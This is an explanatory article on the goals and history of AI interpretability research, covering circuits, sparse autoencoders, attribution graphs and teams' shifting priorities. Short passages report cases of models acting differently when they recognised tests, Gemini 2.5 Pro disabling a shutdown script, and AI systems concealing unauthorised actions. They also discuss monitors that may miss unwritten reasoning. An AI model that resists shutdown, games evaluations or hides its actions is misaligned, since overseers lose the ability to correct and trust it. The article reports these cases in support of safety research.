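# Goals of interpretability research: basic science, automation and applied use

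## What is interpretability research, and what are its three goals?

Interpretability research studies why AI models behave as they do, often by examining the numbers inside them. Most of it now concerns large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Its best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, studies a network's internal parts and computations. The field has three goals: to understand how models work (basic science), to automate the analysis so that it can scale to very large models, and to put the results to practical use, for instance in safety checks before a company releases a model. Robert Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, said the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds within five years.

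### Why a trained network is hard to read

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. A language model turns text into lists of numbers, passes them through layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for each possible next word. The output depends on the parameters, the numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. Engineers write the code for the layers, but nobody picks the parameters by hand. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) describes how they are set. Developers start with random values and have the model guess the next word in a piece of text. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct word more likely. After trillions of repetitions, the model can do arithmetic or answer questions about history, though no programmer wrote a procedure for either.

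*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) traces the difficulty of understanding a neural network to the fact that it learned its capabilities and nobody designed them. An ordinary program has named variables and an author who can say what each line is for. Training rewards a network for correct predictions, but not for being laid out in a way people can follow.

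The size of models makes them even harder to understand. Some have trillions of parameters. SBS's *City-Sized Minds* (2026) estimates that even a model with 200 billion parameters, printed in 14-point type, would fill about 46 square miles of paper, enough to cover San Francisco.

Researchers at a company that holds a model can read every parameter and record every internal value for any prompt, which is more than any neuroscientist can do with a brain. But they cannot tell from this record how the model will respond to the next prompt. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that such models were inscrutable "black boxes".

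### The basic concepts

A neuron is a small unit in a layer. It weights and adds the numbers from the previous layer and outputs a single number. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. They change with every word, whereas parameters stay fixed once training ends.

Networks are hard to read partly because a neuron often doesn't stand for a single concept. Anthropic's researchers, who publish their work on the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, reported in 2022 that networks seem to pack many unrelated concepts into one neuron. So researchers look instead for features, which are patterns in the activations that stand for something a person can name. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding* gives "friendship", "screwdrivers" and "Paris" as examples. In much of the research, a feature is a direction, meaning a fixed mixture of neurons.

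A toy case shows what researchers do with a direction. Take a layer of three neurons which, on some input, put out 2, 0.5 and −1. The activation is (2, 0.5, −1). Suppose that the direction (0.6, 0, −0.8) stands for anger in the text. It is a unit direction, of length 1, since 0.36 + 0 + 0.64 = 1. To measure how much anger the activation contains, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results, which gives their dot product:

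2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 + (−1) × (−0.8) = 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 2.0

A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one property. If this probe has a threshold of 1.5, it fires, because 2.0 is higher. The first neuron alone would not have been enough, because the activation (2, 0.5, 1.5) has the same first entry but its dot product with the anger direction is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0.

Steering means adding or subtracting a direction in the activations to change behaviour. Subtracting 2.0 times the anger direction, or (1.2, 0, −1.6), leaves (0.8, 0.5, 0.6). The dot product is then 0.48 + 0 − 0.48 = 0, so the probe no longer detects anger. The second neuron stays at 0.5 because the anger direction is zero there. The later layers use the altered activations, and the researchers check whether the model writes more calmly. If they subtract the same fixed amount everywhere, an activation with an anger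 component of only 0.5 ends at −1.5, well past neutral.

In the 2024 talk *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, Atticus Geiger described a simple way to find a direction for steering a model toward anger or calm. Researchers run many angry texts and many calm texts through the model, average the activations of each group, and take the difference between the averages. They can also train a linear probe and use its direction.

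Three neurons have room for only three directions at right angles to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. Suppose the toy layer does this, and sarcasm has the direction (0, 0.6, −0.8). The dot product of the sarcasm and anger directions is 0.64, so a text with sarcasm at strength 2.5 and no anger gives a reading of 1.6 on the anger probe, which fires wrongly. Such interference does little harm to the network's computation as long as few features are active at once. But it makes the third neuron harder to interpret, because that neuron now responds to both anger and sarcasm. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo the overlap. An SAE is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and nobody has to name the features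 beforehand.

A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out one behaviour, such as retrieving a relevant word from earlier in a sentence. To show that a part belongs to a circuit, researchers use causal interventions, in which they change or remove the part and measure the effect on the output. A probe alone is not enough. Geiger points out that a sufficiently powerful probe only measures how much information about a concept an activation contains. The rest of the network may never use that information.

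Geiger's example is a network that adds three numbers, X, Y and Z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes X + Y, holds the result at some identifiable place, and then adds Z. Researchers run the network on 1, 2 and 3, and again on 4, 5 and 6. The intermediate sum should be 3 in the first run and 9 in the second. They then copy the activation at the suspected place from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the output changes from 6 to 12, since 9 + 3 = 12. An output of 15 would suggest that the place holds the full sum, and an output of 9 would suggest that it holds only X or only Y. An unchanged output of 6 would suggest that the network does not rely on that place. A single 12 could still be luck, so the researchers repeat the swap over many pairs of inputs.

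Quanta Magazine describes models in which several independent clusters of components do the same job, so removing one cluster changes little. In "self-repair", other components take over the function of a part that researchers have switched off. A null result from intervening on a part is therefore weak evidence that the part does nothing.

### Three goals, three tests of success

Basic research succeeds when it produces a true explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes explanations for non-specialists from explanations for theorists, and places mechanistic explanations in the second group. Theorists propose a mechanism, test it with a range of experiments, and refine the theory. An explanation that merely sounds plausible fails, even if it reassures users. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes the most ambitious version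 of this goal, long the main focus of Anthropic's team, as understanding a network's mechanisms fully by decomposing it into interpretable components and describing how they interact. A smaller result, such as a correct account of one circuit, also counts as success.

Automation succeeds when researchers can analyse larger models without more human labour. Sharkey and colleagues break the work into three steps, each of which can take a researcher's time: decomposing the network into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the description. At one hour per neuron, a million neurons would take one person 500 years, working 2,000 hours a year. An automated method can still be useful if some of its labels are wrong, provided that researchers know how often it goes wrong and can correct for it.

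Applied work succeeds if it leads to a better decision or a better system. "Better" requires a comparison, which the field has often left vague. Jessica Hullman argues in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that calls for work on "concrete tasks" will not settle what works until researchers define that phrase formally. Decision theory offers a strict definition, under which information has value only if some possible finding would change what the decision-maker does. If a company would release its model whatever a probe showed, even a perfectly accurate probe has no value for that decision. *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* advises practical researchers to work on problems that standard machine learning, which trains models on examples of good and bad behaviour, is structurally unable to handle. Outside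 research, it recommends usually trying a simpler fix before interpretability.

The three tests can give different verdicts on the same neuron. Imagine one that is strongly active on French text.

In basic research, the aim is to find out whether a claim such as "this neuron detects French" is true. Researchers would try to disprove the claim by testing the neuron on Haitian Creole, English sentences full of French surnames, and French typed without accents. They would also set the neuron's activation to zero and check whether the model's predictions get worse on French and stay the same on Spanish. They might find that the neuron is also active on recipes, in which case they would have to change the label.

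For automation, being right about this one neuron matters much less than having a procedure that works for every neuron with a reasonable amount of resources. In this case, the procedure would have to propose the label, find the recipes and correct itself without a person reading along. A method that mislabels the French neuron but gets 95 percent of the others right may still be good.

Suppose a company wants to send French messages to French-speaking staff. Ordinary language-detection software can identify those messages from the text alone. Unless the neuron detects messages that the software misses, the company gains nothing from it, even though the explanation is true. Conversely, a direction that reliably signals fraud would be worth monitoring even if nobody could explain how the network computes it.

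### Where the boundaries blur

A single project often serves more than one goal, and the names researchers use for their work do not match the goals closely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a statement by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, sorts research by method and aim. The method either uses the model's internals (white-box) or uses only its inputs and written outputs (black-box), and the aim is either to understand behaviour or something else.

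| | To understand behaviour | For another purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses internals (white-box)** | Mechanistic interpretability | "Model internals" work, such as steering |
| **Uses only inputs and outputs (black-box)** | Black-box interpretability | Ordinary machine learning |

The intervention on the adding network belongs at the top left. Nanda and colleagues give an example from Anthropic for the top right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well on Anthropic's alignment tests partly because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this recognition from the model's activations, some misaligned behaviour appeared. They worked on the internals throughout, but their aim was to control the model, and their understanding of what was going on inside it was very incomplete.

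The example at the bottom left is the Google DeepMind team's investigation of why Gemini 2.5 Pro, halfway through a set of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. The researchers read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and saw signs that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they rewrote the prompt to give shutdown clear precedence, the model always complied. They tested their explanation causally without looking at the model's activations.

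Basic research as defined above is in the left-hand column, while applied work can be in any of the four boxes. Automation has no box because the table sorts projects by method and purpose, not by who or what does the work.

Even the word "mechanistic" has no single agreed meaning. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) found four uses of it. The narrowest technical use requires a causal claim, so a probe on its own would not qualify. A broader one covers any exploration of a model's internals, including probing. In the cultural uses, the word indicates membership of a research movement more than a method.

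Nanda and colleagues also distinguish applied from pragmatic interpretability. Applied interpretability takes a real present-day task as its objective, such as monitoring for misuse, and is finished when the task goes well. Pragmatic interpretability uses a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a larger goal. The Sonnet 4.5 case can count as applied work because it repaired one pre-release test. It can also count as pragmatic work if treated as practice for later, more capable models that may also behave differently under test, in which case the result matters mainly for what it suggests about which methods will work then. A proxy task can also be about understanding. In one experiment, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and had colleagues who did not know the goal try to find it, which tests an explanation and a safety tool together.

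Geiger divides the field differently, into predicting, controlling and understanding models, and assigns methods to each. Probes are for prediction, and steering is for control, where it competes with prompting and with fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. For understanding he relies on interventions like the swap in the adding network, and he regards only this part as the core of mechanistic interpretability. His "understanding" is close to the basic-research goal. An applied project might need prediction or control, but having them does not make the project a success, because a probe can predict very well without changing anyone's decision. Automation is again missing from the list, though near the end of the talk Geiger says he wants to scale up the analysis by training on the results of interventions. He complains that sparse autoencoders learn only from passively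 recorded activations, which he compares to doing science without running experiments.

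## How have the leading teams' priorities changed since 2020?

From 2020 to 2024, the best-known teams said they wanted to reverse-engineer neural networks by working out from the trained parameters what procedure a network follows. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from this aim, and Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Both now prioritise AI safety problems, though Anthropic's team still runs a basic science programme.

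### 2020 to 2022: features and circuits

Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, then at OpenAI, set out the original programme in *Zoom In* (2020). They studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and argued that people can understand both its features and the circuits that connect them. One circuit detects cars by combining detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels, and responds most strongly when the windows are at the top and the wheels at the bottom.

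They also conjectured that similar features and circuits form in different networks, which they called universality. If this held strongly, researchers could save a great deal of work by compiling something like a periodic table of visual features and reusing it on every new model. Otherwise they would have to pick a few important models and hope that developers stopped replacing them every year. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a 2021 interview, Olah called the recurrence of the same circuits the most remarkable part of the findings. He defended the small scale of the work by arguing that researchers can understand such small pieces objectively.

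In 2021, Olah and several colleagues who had left OpenAI helped to found Anthropic, where the team turned to language models. That December, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage and colleagues said they wanted to reverse-engineer a language model, much as a programmer turns a compiled program back into readable source code (quoted in testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*). Their reason was safety, since developers kept discovering capabilities in a model years after training it. They hoped that reverse engineering might even help people anticipate problems in models that nobody had built yet.

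### 2023: foundations first, and an objection

By 2023 superposition had become the main obstacle. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) explained why his team was still working on it while commercial models grew far beyond anything the team could analyse. He wanted to build a foundation of well-understood features and circuits, then look for larger structures that would make big models manageable. He called all of this extremely speculative.

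Olah argued for starting with small circuits because researchers who start from the question they care about are easily misled. In a vision model that detects dog heads, for example, the layers before the dog-head detector already contain detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, and a linear probe can combine these to predict very accurately whether a dog is present. A researcher looking for a dog detector will therefore "find" one in a layer where the network has not yet built it. Claims about a small circuit are safer because researchers can check them against the parameters, almost as they would check a piece of mathematics. Olah compared circuits to axioms, which mathematicians rarely work from directly but can go back to when they doubt a result.

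Olah hoped that the features of large models would turn out to be organised. Vision models have families of features that differ only in orientation, size or colour. Language models seemed to have neurons for a particular token (a word or piece of a word) in a particular language. With 1,000 tokens and 20 languages, there would be 20,000 such features but only one pattern to learn. Related features also tended to connect to one another, a little like regions of a brain. Nearly all of this evidence came from vision models, and Olah conceded that superposition had made such structure much harder to find in language models.

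Olah also considered having AI do the analysis. Earlier that month, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had used GPT-4 to write explanations of the neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model. Olah saw a significant chance that automation would matter a great deal, since it would let interpretability improve along with AI. But he preferred analysis by humans if they could manage it. This was partly a matter of taste, and he compared automated interpretability to the computer proof of the four colour theorem, which people cannot follow. He worried more about whether an AI system could be trusted to audit others, since it might have faults of its own. Many ways around that problem would make interpretability fail in the same situations as other safety methods. As a compromise, he suggested that AI could speed up the research while humans verified the important parts.

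The ultimate aim was to support claims such as "this model will never lie", which testing cannot do. If a model answers 10,000 random prompts without a lie, researchers can conclude with 95 percent confidence that it lies on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 prompts of that kind, but they cannot conclude the same about other kinds of prompt. Olah thought that researchers with a complete set of a model's features might be able to go through them one by one and so, in some sense, cover all of its behaviour. He called this the team's "north star" but said there was a significant chance it would not work.

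That August Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued against such hopes in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He went through a long list of theories of impact, or accounts of how the research would reduce harm, and found most of them weak. He objected to the plan to go through a model's features one by one because a feature is not dangerous or safe in itself. For example, a feature that responds to guns may belong to a dangerous system or to one that only recognises guns. He also thought that catching deception by reading a model's internals was out of reach, that the field was drawing in too many junior researchers, and that its discoveries might help developers build more powerful models.

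Segerie's objection about guns is a good one, and Olah's note does not answer it, because Olah does not say how researchers would use a list of features to judge the whole model. But the objection does not undermine the scientific programme. Researchers could still find out how a network recognises guns, even if this did little to help them decide whether to release the network.

### 2023 and 2024: sparse autoencoders

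Over the next year and a half, the leading teams worked on sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating the features that a model stores in superposition. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) includes a note by Trenton Bricken, Joshua Batson and colleagues on tackling superposition with dictionary learning, the technique behind these autoencoders. That October the team published results for a one-layer language model, and by May 2024 it had extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. OpenAI followed in June with a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4, and Google DeepMind released a large public collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models that summer.

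Sparse autoencoders seemed able to serve both basic science and automation. They would find the features that Olah's plan required, and do so automatically, so a team could handle a larger model by spending more on computing. Confidence that networks could be fully understood probably peaked in these months. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, defined mechanistic interpretability by its ambition to specify a network's computation completely, potentially as explicitly as pseudocode (a program written out in plain steps). Google DeepMind's team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders in 2025, after disappointing results on practical tasks.

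### 2025: a target date and a change of direction

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei wrote that nobody can stop the progress of AI but that people can steer it. Gülen (2025), in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, reports that Amodei was very concerned about deploying systems so central to the economy and national security without better understanding how they work. He therefore set Anthropic the target that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" (quoted in VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook*).

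Amodei's goal of detecting most problems is much less demanding than Olah's goal of ruling out a whole class of them, and detection does not always need an explanation. It is also an applied goal, set for a team whose main project was still to understand models fully. Amodei allowed more time for that project. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, cites his estimate that it will take five to ten years before companies can reliably understand the internals of their models.

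Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's team, disagreed in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a post he wrote in a personal capacity. He no longer believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, though he had once argued that it was. He later softened the post's framing because he had originally set out to refute a claim Amodei had not explicitly made, that interpretability is the *only* reliable way to detect deception.

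*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on December 1, 2025, announced that Nanda's team had moved over the past year from ambitious reverse engineering to trying to solve problems directly. The team would choose problems that must be solved for the arrival of AI with general human-level abilities to go well, and where its skills gave it an advantage over other researchers. It would measure progress by experiment. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda began with work that had influenced the change. His first example was Anthropic's study of how Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's team announced its own change of course a year later.

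### Anthropic's update of December 2026

The Anthropic team's main project had been to understand networks fully. In an update published on December 3, 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote that over the previous year the team had moved substantially toward research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had also started to study model cognition at several levels of abstraction.

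Several of Lindsey's reasons come from the needs of people doing safety work now. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Someone then has to find out why and explain it to the public. The answer often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which part of its context led to the decision, and Lindsey considers these natural questions for interpretability. His team had put significant effort into Anthropic's inquiries into recent cybersecurity incidents, including one involving cyber testing by the UK's AI Security Institute.

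Anthropic also wants to catch misbehaviour as it happens. Monitors that only read text may miss more of it now, because less of the newest models' thinking appears in writing. Another goal is to predict the effects of training. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly": attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Priorities also changed because a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, whereas translating internal activity into text was proving tractable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) describes using one such translator to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It reports cases where the model believed that it was being tested but did not say so. Anthropic now runs monitors built on similar tools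 in production, though Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

The team's two near-term applied projects are to monitor for misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down and to trace unwanted behaviour to its root causes. Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the update, describes how the tracing works. Researchers change the context and resample the response, examine the model's activations, and look for the components responsible. AI research agents have made some early progress at finding components related to alignment problems, so the team now uses the automation that Olah had hoped to avoid.

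The remaining basic science covers model cognition and generalization, meaning how what a model learns carries over to situations outside its training. A July 2026 paper shows what the team means by cognition. *What Anthropic’s J-space research means for the future of AI* (Bergmann, 2026) explains that Anthropic found patterns in a subset of Claude's computations, the "J-space", that resemble a prominent model of conscious thought. Anthropic claimed only an analogy, though many readers took this as a claim that Claude is conscious.

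Research of this kind starts from a question about the whole model, and Olah used his story of the dog detector to warn against starting there. He had always expected the most interesting work to happen at higher levels, but he wanted the foundation first. Anthropic's team has gone ahead without a complete foundation, so it needs other ways to catch its mistakes. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with independent methods.

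### OpenAI's talks with Goodfire

There are also signs of renewed interest in basic work. In 2026, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire, an interpretability startup, about a possible acquisition or partnership. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* while at OpenAI and is now at Goodfire. Anthropic had already taken part in a $50 million investment in the company, as VentureBeat reported in 2025.

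Talks are weak evidence of a research priority, since a company may want a startup for its staff or products. But some of Goodfire's recent work is basic research. By mid-November 2026 it had published two posts arguing that individual neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. Goodfire found, according to a summary by testingthewaters, that removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in a model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 percent. If a model relies mostly on a few neurons at any moment, researchers in the original programme may have given up on neurons too early.

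Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme reached a similar view of neurons that month. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on safety tasks, such as detecting harmful text and finding behaviours deliberately hidden in a model. A companion post makes the theoretical case. Both posts appeared days before Lindsey's update, so people at Anthropic were still reconsidering a basic question about the units of a network while the team was announcing its shift to applied work.

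### Stated aims and actual effort

The table lists the main statements. The last column is a judgement about which goal each of them put first.

| Year | Team | Stated aim | Dominant goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Olah's group at OpenAI | Explain a vision model through its features and circuits | Basic science |
| 2021 | Anthropic | Reverse-engineer language models | Basic science |
| May 2023 | OpenAI | Have one language model explain the neurons of another | Automation |
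| May 2023 | Anthropic | Resolve superposition first, then scale up | Basic science |
| April 2025 | Anthropic (its chief executive) | Reliably detect most model problems by 2027 | Applied use |
| December 2025 | Google DeepMind | Solve safety problems directly and measure progress by experiment | Applied use, often through proxy tasks |
| December 2026 | Anthropic | Help safety work now or within 6 to 18 months | Applied use, with some basic science |

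It is much harder to establish how the teams divided their time and computing power, because none of them appears to have published a breakdown by goal. The dates are also imprecise, since Google DeepMind and Anthropic both described changes that had taken place "over the past year", well before the announcements. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers were already examining Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a pre-release safety assessment while full understanding was still their official long-term project.

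Publication counts are only weak evidence of a team's priorities. Anthropic's *Research* page lists 232 posts across all seven teams, of which 35 (about 15 percent) are by the interpretability team and 50 by the alignment team. But the page does not sort posts by goal, and a post may be a short note or, like the July 2026 paper, as long as a book. The titles Anthropic listed for October and November 2025 lean toward basic science: a study of whether models can report on their own internal states, another of the geometry behind a counting task, and small technical updates. The list probably understates applied work, because engineers can spend months on a production monitor without publishing a paper.

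## How close are researchers to explaining a whole network?

Nobody has explained a whole language model. Researchers have traced single behaviours through a commercial model, and in 2026 a team split a small language model into about 10,000 parts. But a group with a very strict standard of explanation wrote in January 2026 that the largest network it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. How close the field seems to its original aim of explaining a whole network depends on how one tests an explanation.

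### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small

The next word after "When Anna and Tom sat down to lunch, Tom passed the salt to" should be "Anna", the indirect object. GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model from OpenAI, preferred the right name in 99.3 percent of 100,000 such sentences, and *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) set out to explain how it does this. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every possible next word a score, called a logit. The right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's. A gap of that size makes a name about 35 times as probable, since e^3.56 ≈ 35.

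The explanation concerns attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one word to another. GPT-2 Small has 144 of them, 12 in each layer. A head "attends" to the words it takes information from.

The researchers traced the circuit backward from the output with a causal intervention called path patching. They ran the model on a second sentence with the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as Paul, Ruth and Ben, so that no name was the obvious answer. Then they ran the original sentence again, replaced one head's output with its output on the second sentence, and let the change affect the final scores only by paths that bypassed all other heads. If the gap between the two names' scores shrank a lot, the head was supplying the answer directly.

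Three late heads stood out. They attended mostly to the right name and seemed to copy whatever name they attended to. To check the copying, the researchers passed each name through a head's parameters as if the head attended only to that name. That name was among the top five candidates more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. The researchers then patched the routes into these "name movers" to find the heads that influenced them, and repeated the process back toward the early layers until they had identified 26 heads in seven classes.

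| Class of head | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Store, at the word after the first "Tom", the information that "Tom" came before it |
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "Tom", find the first one and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | Do the same by another route, using what the previous-token heads stored |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry that position to the end of the sentence, which reduces the name movers' attention to "Tom" |
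| Name movers | Attend to the remaining name, "Anna", and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps as a hedge |
| Backup name movers | Copy the name if the name movers are switched off |

Further patching showed that the early heads pass on the repeated name's position much more than its identity. Wang and colleagues found that patching in outputs from sentences with different position information reduced the gap at least 88 percent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Patching in outputs from sentences with a different name in the same position had less than 8 percent of that effect.

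They then tested the whole circuit, first for faithfulness, which is whether the circuit can do the task when everything outside it is switched off. To switch off each outside head, they replaced its output with its average over sentences with unrelated names. They didn't set the output to zero because later layers may rely on the head's usual average. The averaged output still carries the information that a name belongs here, but not which name. The circuit alone kept a gap of 3.10, or 87 percent of the original 3.56.

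But a smaller circuit, without the backup and negative name movers, came even closer, within about 0.1 of the full model. Faithfulness alone therefore can't show that an explanation is complete. The researchers had found the backup heads by switching off all the name movers to check whether they had missed any similar heads. To their surprise, the gap fell by only 5 percent.

Their second test, completeness, removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. If the circuit includes everything the model uses, the performance of both should drop equally. The 26-head circuit passed when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, the circuit and the model differed on some by up to 3.09, nearly the whole original gap. A third test, minimality, checks for unnecessary parts, and every head mattered at least a little.

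The explanation also led to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause more errors. The model chose the wrong name 23.4 percent of the time when an extra sentence such as "Anna had a good day" came in the middle, but only 0.4 percent of the time when the extra sentence repeated "Tom" instead. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could find such examples without knowing the circuit.

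The 87 percent figure also comes from comparing two averages over sentences from 15 templates, so it doesn't show that the circuit and the model agree on each sentence, or on other kinds of text. And the circuit leaves out the model's neurons. Switching off all the neuron layers after the first made the model unable to do the task, so even this very simple behaviour depends on parts the explanation doesn't cover.

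### Sparse autoencoders and the error they leave

Attention heads and neurons are parts that a network's designers supplied. If features overlap, as the superposition hypothesis holds, researchers need other parts, and sparse autoencoders look for them by training. For an activation x, the autoencoder computes a strength f for each feature in its dictionary, never below zero. It multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to get a reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make the following quantity small across many activations:

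loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages using many features at once, and λ sets its weight. The directions all have length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty without using fewer features, by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

The earlier toy layer shows how this separates overlapping features. Its anger direction was (0.6, 0, −0.8) and its sarcasm direction was (0, 0.6, −0.8). A text with sarcasm at 2.5 and no anger has the activation (0, 1.5, −2), which gave a reading of 1.6 on the anger probe. If the autoencoder outputs sarcasm at 2.5 and no anger, the reconstruction is perfect and, with λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25. If it also outputs anger at 1.6, the squared error is 1.6² = 2.56 and the penalty is 0.1 × 4.1 = 0.41, for a loss of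 2.97. Training reduces the loss, so it favours the first output, which is correct.

Sarcasm at 2.45 gives a loss of 0.0025 + 0.245 = 0.2475, slightly less than the loss at the true value, so the penalty pushes strengths below their true size. Some later autoencoders drop the penalty and instead keep a fixed number of the strongest features.

On real models the reconstruction is never perfect. To see how much the error matters, researchers replace the original activation with the reconstruction, run the rest of the model, and measure how much its prediction loss rises. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next word.

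Many papers report the result as "loss recovered", which can make an autoencoder look far better than it is because the baseline is a completely broken model. Suppose that the model's loss is 2, that it rises to 3 with the autoencoder inserted, and that it would be 13 if researchers wiped out the activations. The autoencoder has then recovered (13 − 3)/(13 − 2), or 91 percent. But a rise from 2 to 3 means that the model typically gives the correct word less than half its former probability.

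In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq prefers to measure the damage by how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model that performs as badly as the damaged one. The best result he knew of, for OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoder, was about 10 percent of the original compute. He guessed that most others would score between 1 and 10 percent, or worse. These figures are for one autoencoder at one layer, while a study of circuits needs several at once. A comment in the same thread suggests that large omissions cause only small rises in loss because 5 percent of GPT-4's circuits might be enough to predict many of the most common words.

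The conversion depends on knowing how loss falls with compute for that kind of model, which is hard to estimate, and it doesn't show which abilities the damaged model has lost. According to one reply, autoencoders may be useful for practical tasks despite the error. A good score also doesn't prove that the features are the right ones since, as Bushnaq points out, the network's own neurons reconstruct its activations perfectly.

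His deeper objection is that there may be no single correct dictionary. Imagine a model that represents 1,000 animals in a space of 50 attributes, such as size and furriness. One circuit stores facts about elephants and reads the elephant direction. Another computes whether someone with allergies is at risk and reads the furriness direction. An activation can be written as a sum of animals or a sum of attributes, but including both would count everything twice. If researchers choose a dictionary of animals, the allergy circuit appears to have a thousand small connections, while a dictionary of attributes makes the elephant circuit appear to have fifty.

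A critic replied that animals in such a model are just bundles of attributes, so the dictionary should contain the attributes. Bushnaq answered that some circuits still read particular bundles, and that researchers would hardly recognise those circuits in a diagram made of attributes. He suggested taking apart the computations first, then inferring the features from what those computations read and write.

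### Attribution graphs

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They replaced its neurons with a cross-layer transcoder, which they trained with 30 million features across all layers. A transcoder imitates what the neurons compute from their inputs, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations at one point. The imitation is imperfect, so they included the leftover error in their diagram.

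For each prompt, the researchers add "error nodes" to make up the difference between the imitation and the original model. Nobody can interpret these nodes. The researchers also copy the original model's attention patterns and keep them fixed. They then use this hybrid to compute an attribution graph, whose nodes are features and whose links show how strongly one feature contributes to another. They discard the weak links and group related features by hand.

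For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph shows Dallas features activating Texas features, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". It also shows a weaker shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin. The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by intervening on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it gave answers that were not capitals. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

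This is good evidence that the model takes the intermediate step, because a memorised answer would not have changed in that way. Some other checks are weaker because the intervention method holds early layers at chosen values, so certain effects on features in those layers automatically agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model", a 2025 Anthropic paper, reports that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published cases are among the successes, and even those show only a small fraction of the mechanisms in the model. Anthropic said at the time that understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words.

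The incomplete dictionary also makes negative results ambiguous. When Claude wrote rhyming couplets, the researchers found features for the planned rhyme word active at the end of the first line, before the second had begun, in only about half of the poems. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word. The graphs also take attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why the model attended to "Dallas", which is the kind of question the indirect-object study answered.

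### Sparse weights and parameter decomposition

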